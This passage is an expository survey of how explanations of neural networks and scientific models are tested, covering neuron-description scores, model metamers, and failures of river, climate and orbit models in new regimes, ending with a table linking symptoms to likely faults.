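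The score is the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the neuron more than the control does. A perfect score is 1, and a description unrelated to the neuron should score about 0.5. Kopf and colleagues checked the method on neurons in the final layer, where each neuron stands for a known category. The true labels scored 0.98 to 0.99 on average, and random labels scored 0.44 to 0.49.

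They then scored three methods of writing descriptions, using 50 neurons from the second-to-last layer of each network:

| Network and training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, objects | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50, objects | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, objects | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, objects | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161, scenes | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
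| ResNet50, scenes | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT has or shares the highest AUC on five of the six networks, but it also chooses its descriptions by AUC, which may give it an advantage. Kopf and colleagues' other score is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of pictures, divided by the standard deviation on the controls. CLIP-Dissect scores highest by that measure on five of the six networks.

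MILAN's low scores are harder to interpret. It often writes vague descriptions such as "white areas" or "nothing", which a text-to-image program can't draw reliably. A description could therefore be true of a neuron and still score low. Kopf and colleagues reply that the description is also at fault in such cases, since people should be able to understand it.

For language models, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, have a language model write texts that fit the description, and compare the feature's activations on these with its activations on random natural texts. Their score, *Clarity*, is equivalent to

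$$\text{Clarity}=\left|\,2\,\text{AUC}-1\,\right|$$

An AUC of 0.95 gives a Clarity of 0.90, and an AUC of 0.5 gives zero. Because of the absolute value, an AUC of 0.05 also gives 0.90, so a description whose texts reliably lower the activation can score as well as one whose texts raise it. This suits neurons that encode a concept by becoming less active, but someone who needs inputs that raise the activation would also need to check that the AUC is above 0.5.

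Clarity can catch errors that are easy to miss in natural texts. One feature responds to the idiom of having something "under one's belt", but its description was just "belt". The word "belt" appears in the natural texts that activate the feature strongly, so the description looks right. But when a language model writes new sentences about belts, most of them are presumably about clothing, and the feature does not respond.

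Researchers still use and adapt such tests in 2026. *LINE* (2026), in which a language model repeatedly revises its descriptions of vision neurons, uses CoSy's two scores. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) scores descriptions by a mean activation rate and reports a clear advantage over six earlier methods on two image networks. For language models, *SAEExplainer* (2026) asks for varied test sentences of 15 to 30 words that each match the description unambiguously. Requiring unambiguous matches makes the test easier because it leaves out the borderline cases where a description is most likely to fail.

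### Inputs outside the description

A generated text can show only that some inputs matching the description activate the feature. *Circuit Insights* (2025) gives the example of a feature that the website Neuronpedia describes as "snippets of python code using matplotlib", a program for drawing graphs. The feature also responds to the biology term "receptor", which appears in many of the texts that activate it most strongly. A generator following the description would write graph-drawing code, which is unlikely to mention receptors, so its texts could miss this response.

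The control texts are unlikely to reveal the problem either. If every generated piece of code activated the feature, and one control text in 10,000 contained "receptor" and activated it even more strongly, the AUC would fall only from 1 to 0.9999. The description could score almost perfectly even if half of the feature's strongest responses were to receptors.

To find such inputs, a tester has to start from the feature instead of the description. To compute their *Purity* score, Puri and colleagues collect natural texts that activate the feature to different degrees and have a language model rate whether each one fits the description. The score falls if texts that don't fit produce strong activations. The Purity test thus checks for inputs that activate the feature but that the description leaves out, whereas Clarity uses samples of the inputs that the description allows. The survey *Interpreting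 Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) also treats covering everything the feature responds to as a separate requirement for a description.

A description can get a high score of one kind and a low score of the other. Puri and colleagues examined descriptions of features in Llama-3.1-8B produced by a program tuned to do well on a forward test, in which a language model reads a description and predicts the feature's activations. Many descriptions that scored high on this test had low Purity. The top tenth were only slightly better than average on Clarity and were worse than average on Purity. Descriptions from the researchers' own method had slightly lower Clarity but much higher Purity.

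Forward tests also have problems. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices in the testing procedure dominate the variation in scores. It describes *fuzzing*, a common forward test in which a language model sees a text with some words marked and judges whether they fit the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) finds that the marks can reveal the answer. On one set of items, a rule based only on the number of marks scored 0.935. A rule that checked for a mark at one fixed position scored 0.994, although the researchers chose that position after seeing the data. A test that generates new texts from the description avoids this shortcut, because the score comes from the feature's response.

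Neither approach shows whether the feature affects what the network does. To test this, Puri and colleagues change the feature's activation while the language model writes and check whether the described concept appears more often. If the concept appears in 10 per cent of texts with the feature switched off, and its highest rate across the changes tested is 40 per cent, the score is $(0.4-0.1)/(1-0.1)$, or about 0.33. A description can have high Clarity and still score zero on this test if the rest of the network does not use the feature.

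### Inputs that only the model treats as the same

Strong responses to well-chosen inputs can also hide a large difference between a model and the system it is meant to explain. In perception research, *metamers* are physically different stimuli that a system processes as equivalent, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow to a person. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues constructed metamers for artificial networks and showed them to people.

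Researchers recorded the activations at one stage of a network as it processed a natural picture, such as one of a dog. They then adjusted an image of random noise until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. All later stages also responded in nearly the same way, so the network classified the adjusted noise as a dog. If the network ignores the same differences between images as human vision does, people should also recognise the adjusted noise as a dog.

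People had to choose between 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. They could recognise most metamers from early stages of the networks, but did little better than guessing on those from the latest stages, many of which looked like noise. The same pattern held for networks that recognise spoken words and for vision networks trained without category labels.

The activations often correlated at close to 1, so poor matching did not explain the result. Three of the five networks in the first vision experiment ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark for predicting brain responses. A network can therefore predict the brain's responses to ordinary pictures very well but be wrong about which other pictures the brain would treat the same way.

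This is a failure of full-set reproduction. If a network is a sound explanation of how people recognise objects, every input that it treats as equivalent to the dog picture should look like a dog to people. The original picture passes trivially, and other photographs of dogs would probably pass too, so the failures appear only when the tester searches the rest of the set.

The neural control experiments made a narrower claim, which metamers don't refute. Bashivan's group tested whether particular images would strongly excite particular neurons in a middle visual area. A network can predict this accurately even if its later stages discard differences that matter to people. But the metamers make it risky to assume that a network that passes one such test will be right about all the inputs it treats alike.

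Feather and colleagues made the metamers more recognisable to people by training networks to resist *adversarial* changes, which are tiny alterations to a picture that fool a network but not a person. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. People still could not fully recognise metamers from the late stages of adversarially trained networks. The more recognisable a metamer was to other networks, the more recognisable it tended to be to people. This suggests that much of the problem comes from peculiarities of each network rather than from something all the networks share and people lack.

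### Where the search for an input begins

The search for metamers started from random noise and had little to steer it towards natural pictures. Many methods of finding inputs favour natural ones. In *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) describe how early searches for inputs that produce a chosen network response often yielded noisy images, and how later researchers added smoothness requirements or image generators to make the results more realistic. When Feather and colleagues added a smoothness requirement, people recognised the metamers more often, though still much less often than natural images. Feather and colleagues point out that this sidesteps the comparison between people and networks, because the extra realism comes from the requirement, not the network.

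The same applies to CoSy and generative causal testing. A text-to-image program makes images that look like photographs or paintings, and GPT-4 writes readable stories, so neither is likely to produce the strange inputs that might expose a fault in an explanation. Testing with these inputs is reasonable if the explanation is only meant to cover ordinary pictures and stories, but it doesn't show that the explanation also holds for inputs the generator would never produce.

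Suhail and colleagues' own method starts from a photograph and hides as many pixels as possible while keeping the network's activations and label nearly unchanged. About 5 per cent of the pixels were enough for one dog, and about 2 per cent for an otter. In another picture, the remaining pixels showed a dog's leash as well as the dog, which suggests that the network had learned to associate the two. The visible parts make sense to people, but every visible pixel comes from a real photograph, so they would make sense even if the network also classified noise as a dog.

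*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) brings this approach closer to trajectories. Its program describes an input that changes over time, such as a long jumper's movements, as a combination of a few learned patterns. It then rebuilds the input from those patterns and feeds the result to the network it is meant to explain. If the network's prediction stays the same, the patterns have kept the information the prediction depends on. But the program starts from the original input and is trained partly to copy it accurately, and a nearly perfect copy would preserve the prediction even if the patterns explained nothing about it. A reconstruction test avoids this problem by withholding the original input.

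## Explanations that failed in a new regime

An error in an explanation can be harmless in one regime and ruin the predictions in another. Göring and colleagues prove that this can happen, and researchers have documented cases in rivers, climate models and neural networks. In most of these cases, researchers tested forward predictions. A backward test would have made some of the errors easier to notice and others harder.

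### River models in a long drought

Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed tests for models that predict a river's flow from the weather, with harder tests for more demanding uses. In the simplest test, a hydrologist calibrates the model on one part of the river's record and checks it on another. If the model will be used to predict flow in a drier climate, the hydrologist should calibrate it on wet years and test it on dry ones. The hardest test also checks the model on a different catchment from the one used to calibrate it. Klemeš considered passing the tests necessary but not sufficient for a model to be adequate.

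The Millennium Drought, which affected south-eastern Australia from about 1997 to 2008, allowed a similar test on many rivers at once. In *Bias in streamflow projections due to climate-induced shifts in catchment response*, Saft, Peel and colleagues calibrated six widely used models on 124 catchments, using all the available records except those from the drought. They then gave the models the drought's weather and compared the predicted flow with the measured flow. This test was somewhat easier than one with models calibrated on wet years alone, because the earlier records included short dry spells.

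The models performed much worse in catchments where a given amount of annual rain no longer produced the usual amount of flow. Where this relationship held, the models had an average Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of about 0.6 and an average bias below 10 per cent. Where it had clearly shifted, their average efficiency was negative, which is worse than always predicting the average flow. They overestimated the flow in these catchments by 93 per cent on average, with averages for individual models ranging from about 36 to 140 per cent.

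This contrast follows partly from how the catchments were grouped. A catchment counted as shifted if its flow during the drought departed from the old relationship with rainfall, so a model calibrated on that relationship should be wrong there. The good results in the other group are more informative because the drought there was about as long and the loss of rain about as severe, which means that dry weather alone did not make the models fail.

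Agreement between the models also did not mean that their predictions were reliable. In most of the shifted catchments, the real flow was lower than all six predictions. A water manager who used the spread of the predictions to measure uncertainty would have underestimated it.

One likely cause is a slow loss of groundwater. Zhang, Fowler and Peel report in *Can conceptual rainfall-runoff models capture multi-annual storage dynamics?* that groundwater in many boreholes in Victoria fell year after year during the drought. Many river models concentrate on seasonal or shorter changes and neglect ones this slow. A single dry year may hardly lower the groundwater, so a model can match decades of ordinary records without including this slow loss. But after seven dry years, rain that would once have reached the river may soak into depleted ground.

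*Conceptual Model Modification and the Millennium Drought of Southeastern Australia* supports this account. The researchers improved the connection between groundwater and the river in GR4J, one of the six models in the earlier study. They calibrated the new version on wetter periods in 137 catchments and tested it on droughts. Its bias was significantly lower than GR4J's, and it improved most where the relationship between rain and flow had changed most. The researchers knew about the drought when they designed it, though, so a drought elsewhere would be a stricter test.

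*Symptoms of performance degradation during multi-annual drought* tested five models on 155 catchments to see which parts of their predictions went wrong. The models mainly overestimated the volume of water, while their predictions of the flow curve's shape degraded less. Most did not recover when the drought ended, as one would expect if the ground takes years to refill.

All these tests ran forward. A backward test would have inferred the drought's rain from the measured flow and compared it with rain gauges, and the error might have looked much smaller. Suppose that a river's annual flow varies with the cube of annual rainfall, so that 10 per cent less rain means 27 per cent less flow. A model that overestimates flow by 93 per cent then needs only 80 per cent of the real rain to match the real flow:

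$$\left(\frac{1}{1.93}\right)^{1/3}\approx 0.80$$

A 20 per cent shortfall caused by falling groundwater could easily be blamed on the rain gauges. Adamovic and colleagues changed their rain records in the Ardèche by about that much because they thought the measurements were wrong. A hydrologist could separate the two causes by checking when the discrepancy began. A badly placed gauge would probably cause a similar error before the drought, while the error from falling groundwater would grow during it.

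A full reconstruction test would make the fault obvious again. If a simulator that includes the groundwater loss received only 80 per cent of the real rain, its output would rise and fall at roughly the right times but be only about half the target flow.

### A climate model and the last ice age

The Community Earth System Model version 2 (CESM2) matches twentieth-century warming well. To fit this record, its developers had adjusted how strongly aerosols, fine particles in the air, affect clouds. But the model's *equilibrium climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, was over 5°C, compared with 2 to 4°C in earlier versions. The recent record wasn't enough to determine whether the higher value was realistic.

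*Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model* (Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues, 2021) tested the climate model CESM2 on the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago. The researchers gave the model the ice sheets and greenhouse gas levels of the time, including about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide. It simulated a world more than 11°C colder than before industrialisation. Indirect evidence, such as the chemistry of fossil shells, indicates a cooling of about 5.6°C (range 4.4 to 6.8°C). The researchers attributed the excess cooling to the model's clouds, which reflected too much additional sunlight as the simulated climate cooled, and so cooled it further.

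In *LGM Paleoclimate Constraints Inform Cloud Parameterizations*, Zhu's group looked for which part of the cloud model was responsible. They used a coarser version of CESM2, changed one part at a time, and ran each version for 100 simulated years.

| Change to the cloud model | Ice-age cooling (°C) | Climate sensitivity (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| Older treatment of turbulence | 8.9 | 6.2 |
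| Older treatment of ice formation | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Limit on ice crystals removed | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| Shorter time step | 8.2 | 4.8 |
| Limit removed and shorter time step | 6.4 | 4.0 |

Developers had replaced the model's equations for how ice forms in clouds without updating the limit on the number of ice crystals. Removing the limit brought the simulated ice age close to the evidence, but it also gave some clouds roughly ten times as many crystals as observers find in real ones. Also cutting the time step from 600 to 75 seconds largely corrected this. If the researchers had checked only temperature, they might have accepted a fix that matched the ice age evidence but made the clouds unrealistic.

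The corrected version, PaleoCalibr, has a sensitivity of 3.9°C. Its ice age was 6.7°C colder than the preindustrial world after 500 simulated years, and the researchers estimate that the cooling would eventually have reached about 7.3°C, which is slightly too much. The ice age is now a fitted output, because the researchers used it to choose the corrections. Warm periods in the more distant past, which the original CESM2 made too hot, would be a more independent test.

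Zhu's group suggested that the fault did not show up in the twentieth century because two errors may have cancelled out: too much warming from greenhouse gases and too much cooling from aerosols. As a made-up example, suppose the real temperature change is $G-0.5A$, where $G$ and $A$ are the increases in greenhouse gases and aerosols, in convenient units. A model that uses $1.5G-A$ exaggerates both effects. If $G$ and $A$ have always been equal, both formulas give $0.5G$, and the temperature record fits both equally well. If greenhouse gases change alone, the model's response is 50 per cent too large.

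Later work suggests that cancellation is only part of the explanation. Duffy, Simpson and colleagues (2026), in *Is the High ECS in CESM2 Degrading Transient Climate Change Projections*, found that the corrections hardly changed the simulated climate of the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. According to a CESM (2026) newsletter summary, they also left the *transient climate response* unchanged. This is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled in an experiment where it rises by 1 per cent a year. Aerosols do not change in that experiment, so they can't be offsetting an excessive response to carbon dioxide. The fault seems to have little effect under moderate warming and a large effect only when the climate changes much more.

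The 2021 paper concluded from this failure that CESM2's projected warming was probably too large. Duffy and colleagues instead consider its projections for this century reasonable, but advise care with simulations that run past 2100. A failure in one regime doesn't by itself show where the model stops being reliable.

The ice-age test ran forward, from greenhouse gases and ice sheets to temperature. A backward test would have asked how much carbon dioxide CESM2 needs for an ice age only 5.6°C colder than the preindustrial world. A rough answer comes from assuming that each doubling warms the simulated ice age by 5.6°C, the sensitivity of the version with the finer grid. Removing the excess cooling of about 5.4°C then requires

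$$190\times 2^{5.4/5.6}\approx 370\ \text{parts per million}$$

Air bubbles trapped in ancient ice show that the real carbon dioxide concentration was about 190 ppm, and even the preindustrial concentration was only about 280 ppm. CESM2 would therefore have implied that the ice age had more carbon dioxide than the warm period that followed it. The backward test would have made this error very hard to explain away, whereas it could make the river models' error look like the result of a faulty gauge.

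Simulating the ice age has since become part of the model's development. Zhu (2025), in *CESM3 and Paleoclimate Working Group*, reported that the next version, CESM3, simulated a much warmer and "reasonable" ice age, although its Atlantic overturning circulation was very weak. In CESM's *May 2026 Newsletter Issue* (2026), the developers wrote that they had finished configuring CESM3 but were still running it towards a stable state before release.

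### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

A neural network can also make excellent predictions without learning the law that governs what it predicts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predicted positions for solar systems it had not seen had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

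The researchers then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun and $r$ is the distance between them. The network's forces were poor. When a program searched for a formula that would fit them, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was

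$$F\propto\cos\big(\cos(2.19\,m_1)\big)$$

which makes no physical sense. Three of the five formulas did not include distance at all. As a control, the researchers gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search found Newton's law every time.

This suggests that whatever the network had learned about orbits did not help it much with forces. It doesn't prove that the network had used five strange laws to predict orbits. The network may not have used forces at all, and the formulas describe its behaviour only after the extra training. A formula search can also return almost anything when it has to fit poor data.

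Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict legal moves in Othello, then trained them further to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong but still had exactly the right set of legal next moves. The networks had kept enough information to predict legal moves but not enough to identify the board. Two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later, so a longer game could expose the difference.

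The orbit experiment was a forward test with a new question about a familiar kind of orbit. A backward test could use a spacecraft with an engine, which none of the training orbits involved. In units where gravity at distance 1 produces an acceleration of 1, the target could be a circle at distance 2 that takes as long to complete as a free orbit at distance 1. The craft would need an inward acceleration of 2. Gravity provides only 0.25 at that distance, so the engine would have to provide the other 1.75.

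Under a law that ignores distance, gravity would still provide 1 and the engine would need to provide only 1. In a correct simulator, that engine setting gives a total of 1.25 instead of 2, and the craft drifts outward. Such a law can look acceptable for planets on nearly circular orbits, because their distance hardly changes, but it fails immediately on this target.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network initially treated neighbouring bins as unrelated. Even after training, its internal map of space was so distorted that a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud in it. Because the network couldn't work out distances reliably, it had little chance of finding a law that depends on them.

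Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the networks could use. To see what the networks had learned, they tried to read different quantities from their internal activity and scored each attempt, again with 1 as a perfect score.

| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
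|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With a hundred positions, the network behaved like Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses. It could fit an ellipse to the past and continue along it. With two positions, it had to work more like Newton. If $r_k$ is the position at step $k$, $a_k$ the acceleration and $\Delta t$ the time between steps, the next position is approximately

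$$r_{k+1}\approx 2r_k-r_{k-1}+a_k\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so the network has to calculate something close to the acceleration to predict well. The force is easy to find inside the network largely because there are few other ways to do the task.

The network with the longer history predicted familiar orbits more accurately, so a forward test on ellipses would favour it even though it represents the force less well. Liu and colleagues speculate that the network with the shorter history would do better in very different situations.

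A comet that passes the sun once and never returns would be a suitable target. Suppose its closest distance to the sun is 1, in the same units. If its speed at that point is below $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, its path is an ellipse, and above that speed it escapes. For a path with an eccentricity of 1.56, Newton's law implies a speed of 1.6 at the closest point. The rule that every orbit is an ellipse implies no speed for this comet, because an ellipse always has an eccentricity below 1. The two-position network might still fail if it had learned the force accurately only for the distances and speeds in its training data.

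### Simplified copies of neural networks

Researchers often try to understand a network by studying a simpler copy of it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether such copies stay accurate on unfamiliar data. They trained networks on tasks such as completing computer code and processing sequences in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. They simplified the networks' internal activity, for example by grouping similar patterns or keeping only the directions in which the activity varied most.

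The copies matched the original networks closely on familiar data but less closely on several tests that required applying the same rules to new combinations. In some cases the copy failed on new data that the original handled correctly. In others the copy did better than the original, which also made it a bad explanation because it didn't reproduce the original's errors.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows how simplifying a network's activity can discard a feature the network has learned. The network had learned to identify an easy feature and a hard one, and the easy feature accounted for more of the variation in its activity. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variation, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the hard one until they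 kept at least four directions. Testing the two-direction version on data where only the easy feature matters would not reveal this failure.

Friedman and colleagues ran their comparisons forward, giving the same inputs to the original and the copy. In a backward test, the target could be a mistake, such as closing the wrong kind of bracket. If the copy can track only six open brackets but the original can track more, the copy predicts that a sequence with seven will produce the mistake, and the original will answer correctly. If the original makes mistakes but the copy never does, the copy gives no inputs for the target. The tester could then search the original directly for a sequence that causes the mistake, which would show that the copy had left something out.

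### Correct equations in a chaotic system

Even an explanation with exactly the right equations can fail when a system becomes chaotic. In the Lorenz model of convection, the parameter $\rho$ represents the strength of the heating. At $\rho=20$, the system settles at one of two resting points, where its first variable is

$$x=\pm\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{3}(\rho-1)}\approx\pm 7.118$$

If someone estimates $\rho$ as 20.02, an error of 0.1 per cent, the predicted resting points move only to about ±7.122. At $\rho=28$, where the same equations are chaotic, an error of 0.1 per cent usually makes the predicted path unrecognisable within about ten time units.

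A small error $\delta_0$ in a chaotic system grows on average as $\delta_0e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. It reaches a tolerance $\varepsilon$ after about

$$t\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta_0}$$

For the Lorenz model at $\rho=28$, $\lambda$ is about 0.9, so an error of one ten-thousandth grows to 1 in about 10 time units. Making the starting error ten times smaller delays this by only about 2.5 time units, so better measurements extend a reconstruction only slightly.

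Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2025), in *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails*, tested this with noisy records from three simulated systems whose equations they knew. Two, the Lorenz and Rössler models, are chaotic, and the third, logistic growth, settles at a stable level. The researchers worked backward from each record to estimate the system's states, parameters and random disturbances, then changed the starting state, by one ten-thousandth in the chaotic systems, and predicted what would have happened instead.

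In the Lorenz model, the predictions went wrong after about 500 steps with the true parameters, about 300 with the estimated ones, and about 10 with parameters drawn at random from the range that the data allowed. The reconstruction of the original record stayed accurate throughout, so these failures could not be detected from the fit. Predictions for logistic growth stayed reasonably close even with uncertain parameters, because the system returns to a stable level, which limited the errors.

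The 500-step figure probably understates how far one can predict with the true parameters. The predictions included estimates of the random disturbances, but the path that Aalaila and colleagues compared them with had no disturbances, so the two would have separated eventually even with perfect estimates. The earlier failures with estimated parameters are better evidence, since the comparison was otherwise the same.

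A reconstruction test has the same problem, because nothing corrects the output if the implied input is slightly wrong. The tester can find out how long a fair test can last by taking an input known to produce the target, changing it by about as much as the generator's rounding would, and running it again. If the two outputs diverge after 10 days, a mismatch on day 30 is not evidence against the explanation. For later days, the tester can compare how much time the outputs spend in different states, as Göring and colleagues do, rather than compare them day by day.

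### From symptom to likely fault

The way a reconstruction fails can help a tester find the fault, once control runs have ruled out an unreachable target. A late or early peak often means the explanation has the wrong delay. The ten-day delay in the tank example made the volume peak about six days too soon. Rules tied to fixed dates, like ruleXplain's, cause a similar error when an epidemic starts late.

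If the timing is right but the size is wrong, the *gain*, the change in output for each unit of change in the input, is probably wrong. In the Australian catchments that shifted, the models' gain was too low for a long drought. After years of low rainfall, the real flow had fallen much further than the models predicted. A tester should therefore vary how long an input lasts as well as how strong it is.

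An explanation may leave out a phase because it lacks either a mechanism or a term for it. The single-tank equation has no mechanism that could make a river rise on a dry summer day. ruleXplain's vocabulary has no term for a long quiet period, even though its simulator can produce such periods.

If an explanation works only near the output it was fitted to, that suggests it contains errors that cancel out there. A single error that has little effect under familiar conditions, like the one in CESM2, can produce the same pattern. Changing one input at a time helps to distinguish the two cases, because cancelling errors give each input the wrong effect even when the change is small, while a single error like CESM2's appears only when the change is large.

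| Symptom | Likely fault | Follow-up experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Right shape at the wrong time | Wrong delay, or rules tied to fixed dates | Apply the same short pulse of input on two different dates and measure how long the output takes to respond each time |
| Right time but wrong size | Wrong gain | Repeat the input at half and double strength, for a short and a long period, and compare the changes in output with those the explanation implies |
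| A missing phase | A missing mechanism, or no term for the phase | Search the simulator for an input that produces the phase, then check whether the explanation can describe that input and predict its effect |
| Success only near the fitted output | Errors that cancel out | Change one input at a time, first slightly and then greatly, while holding the others fixed |
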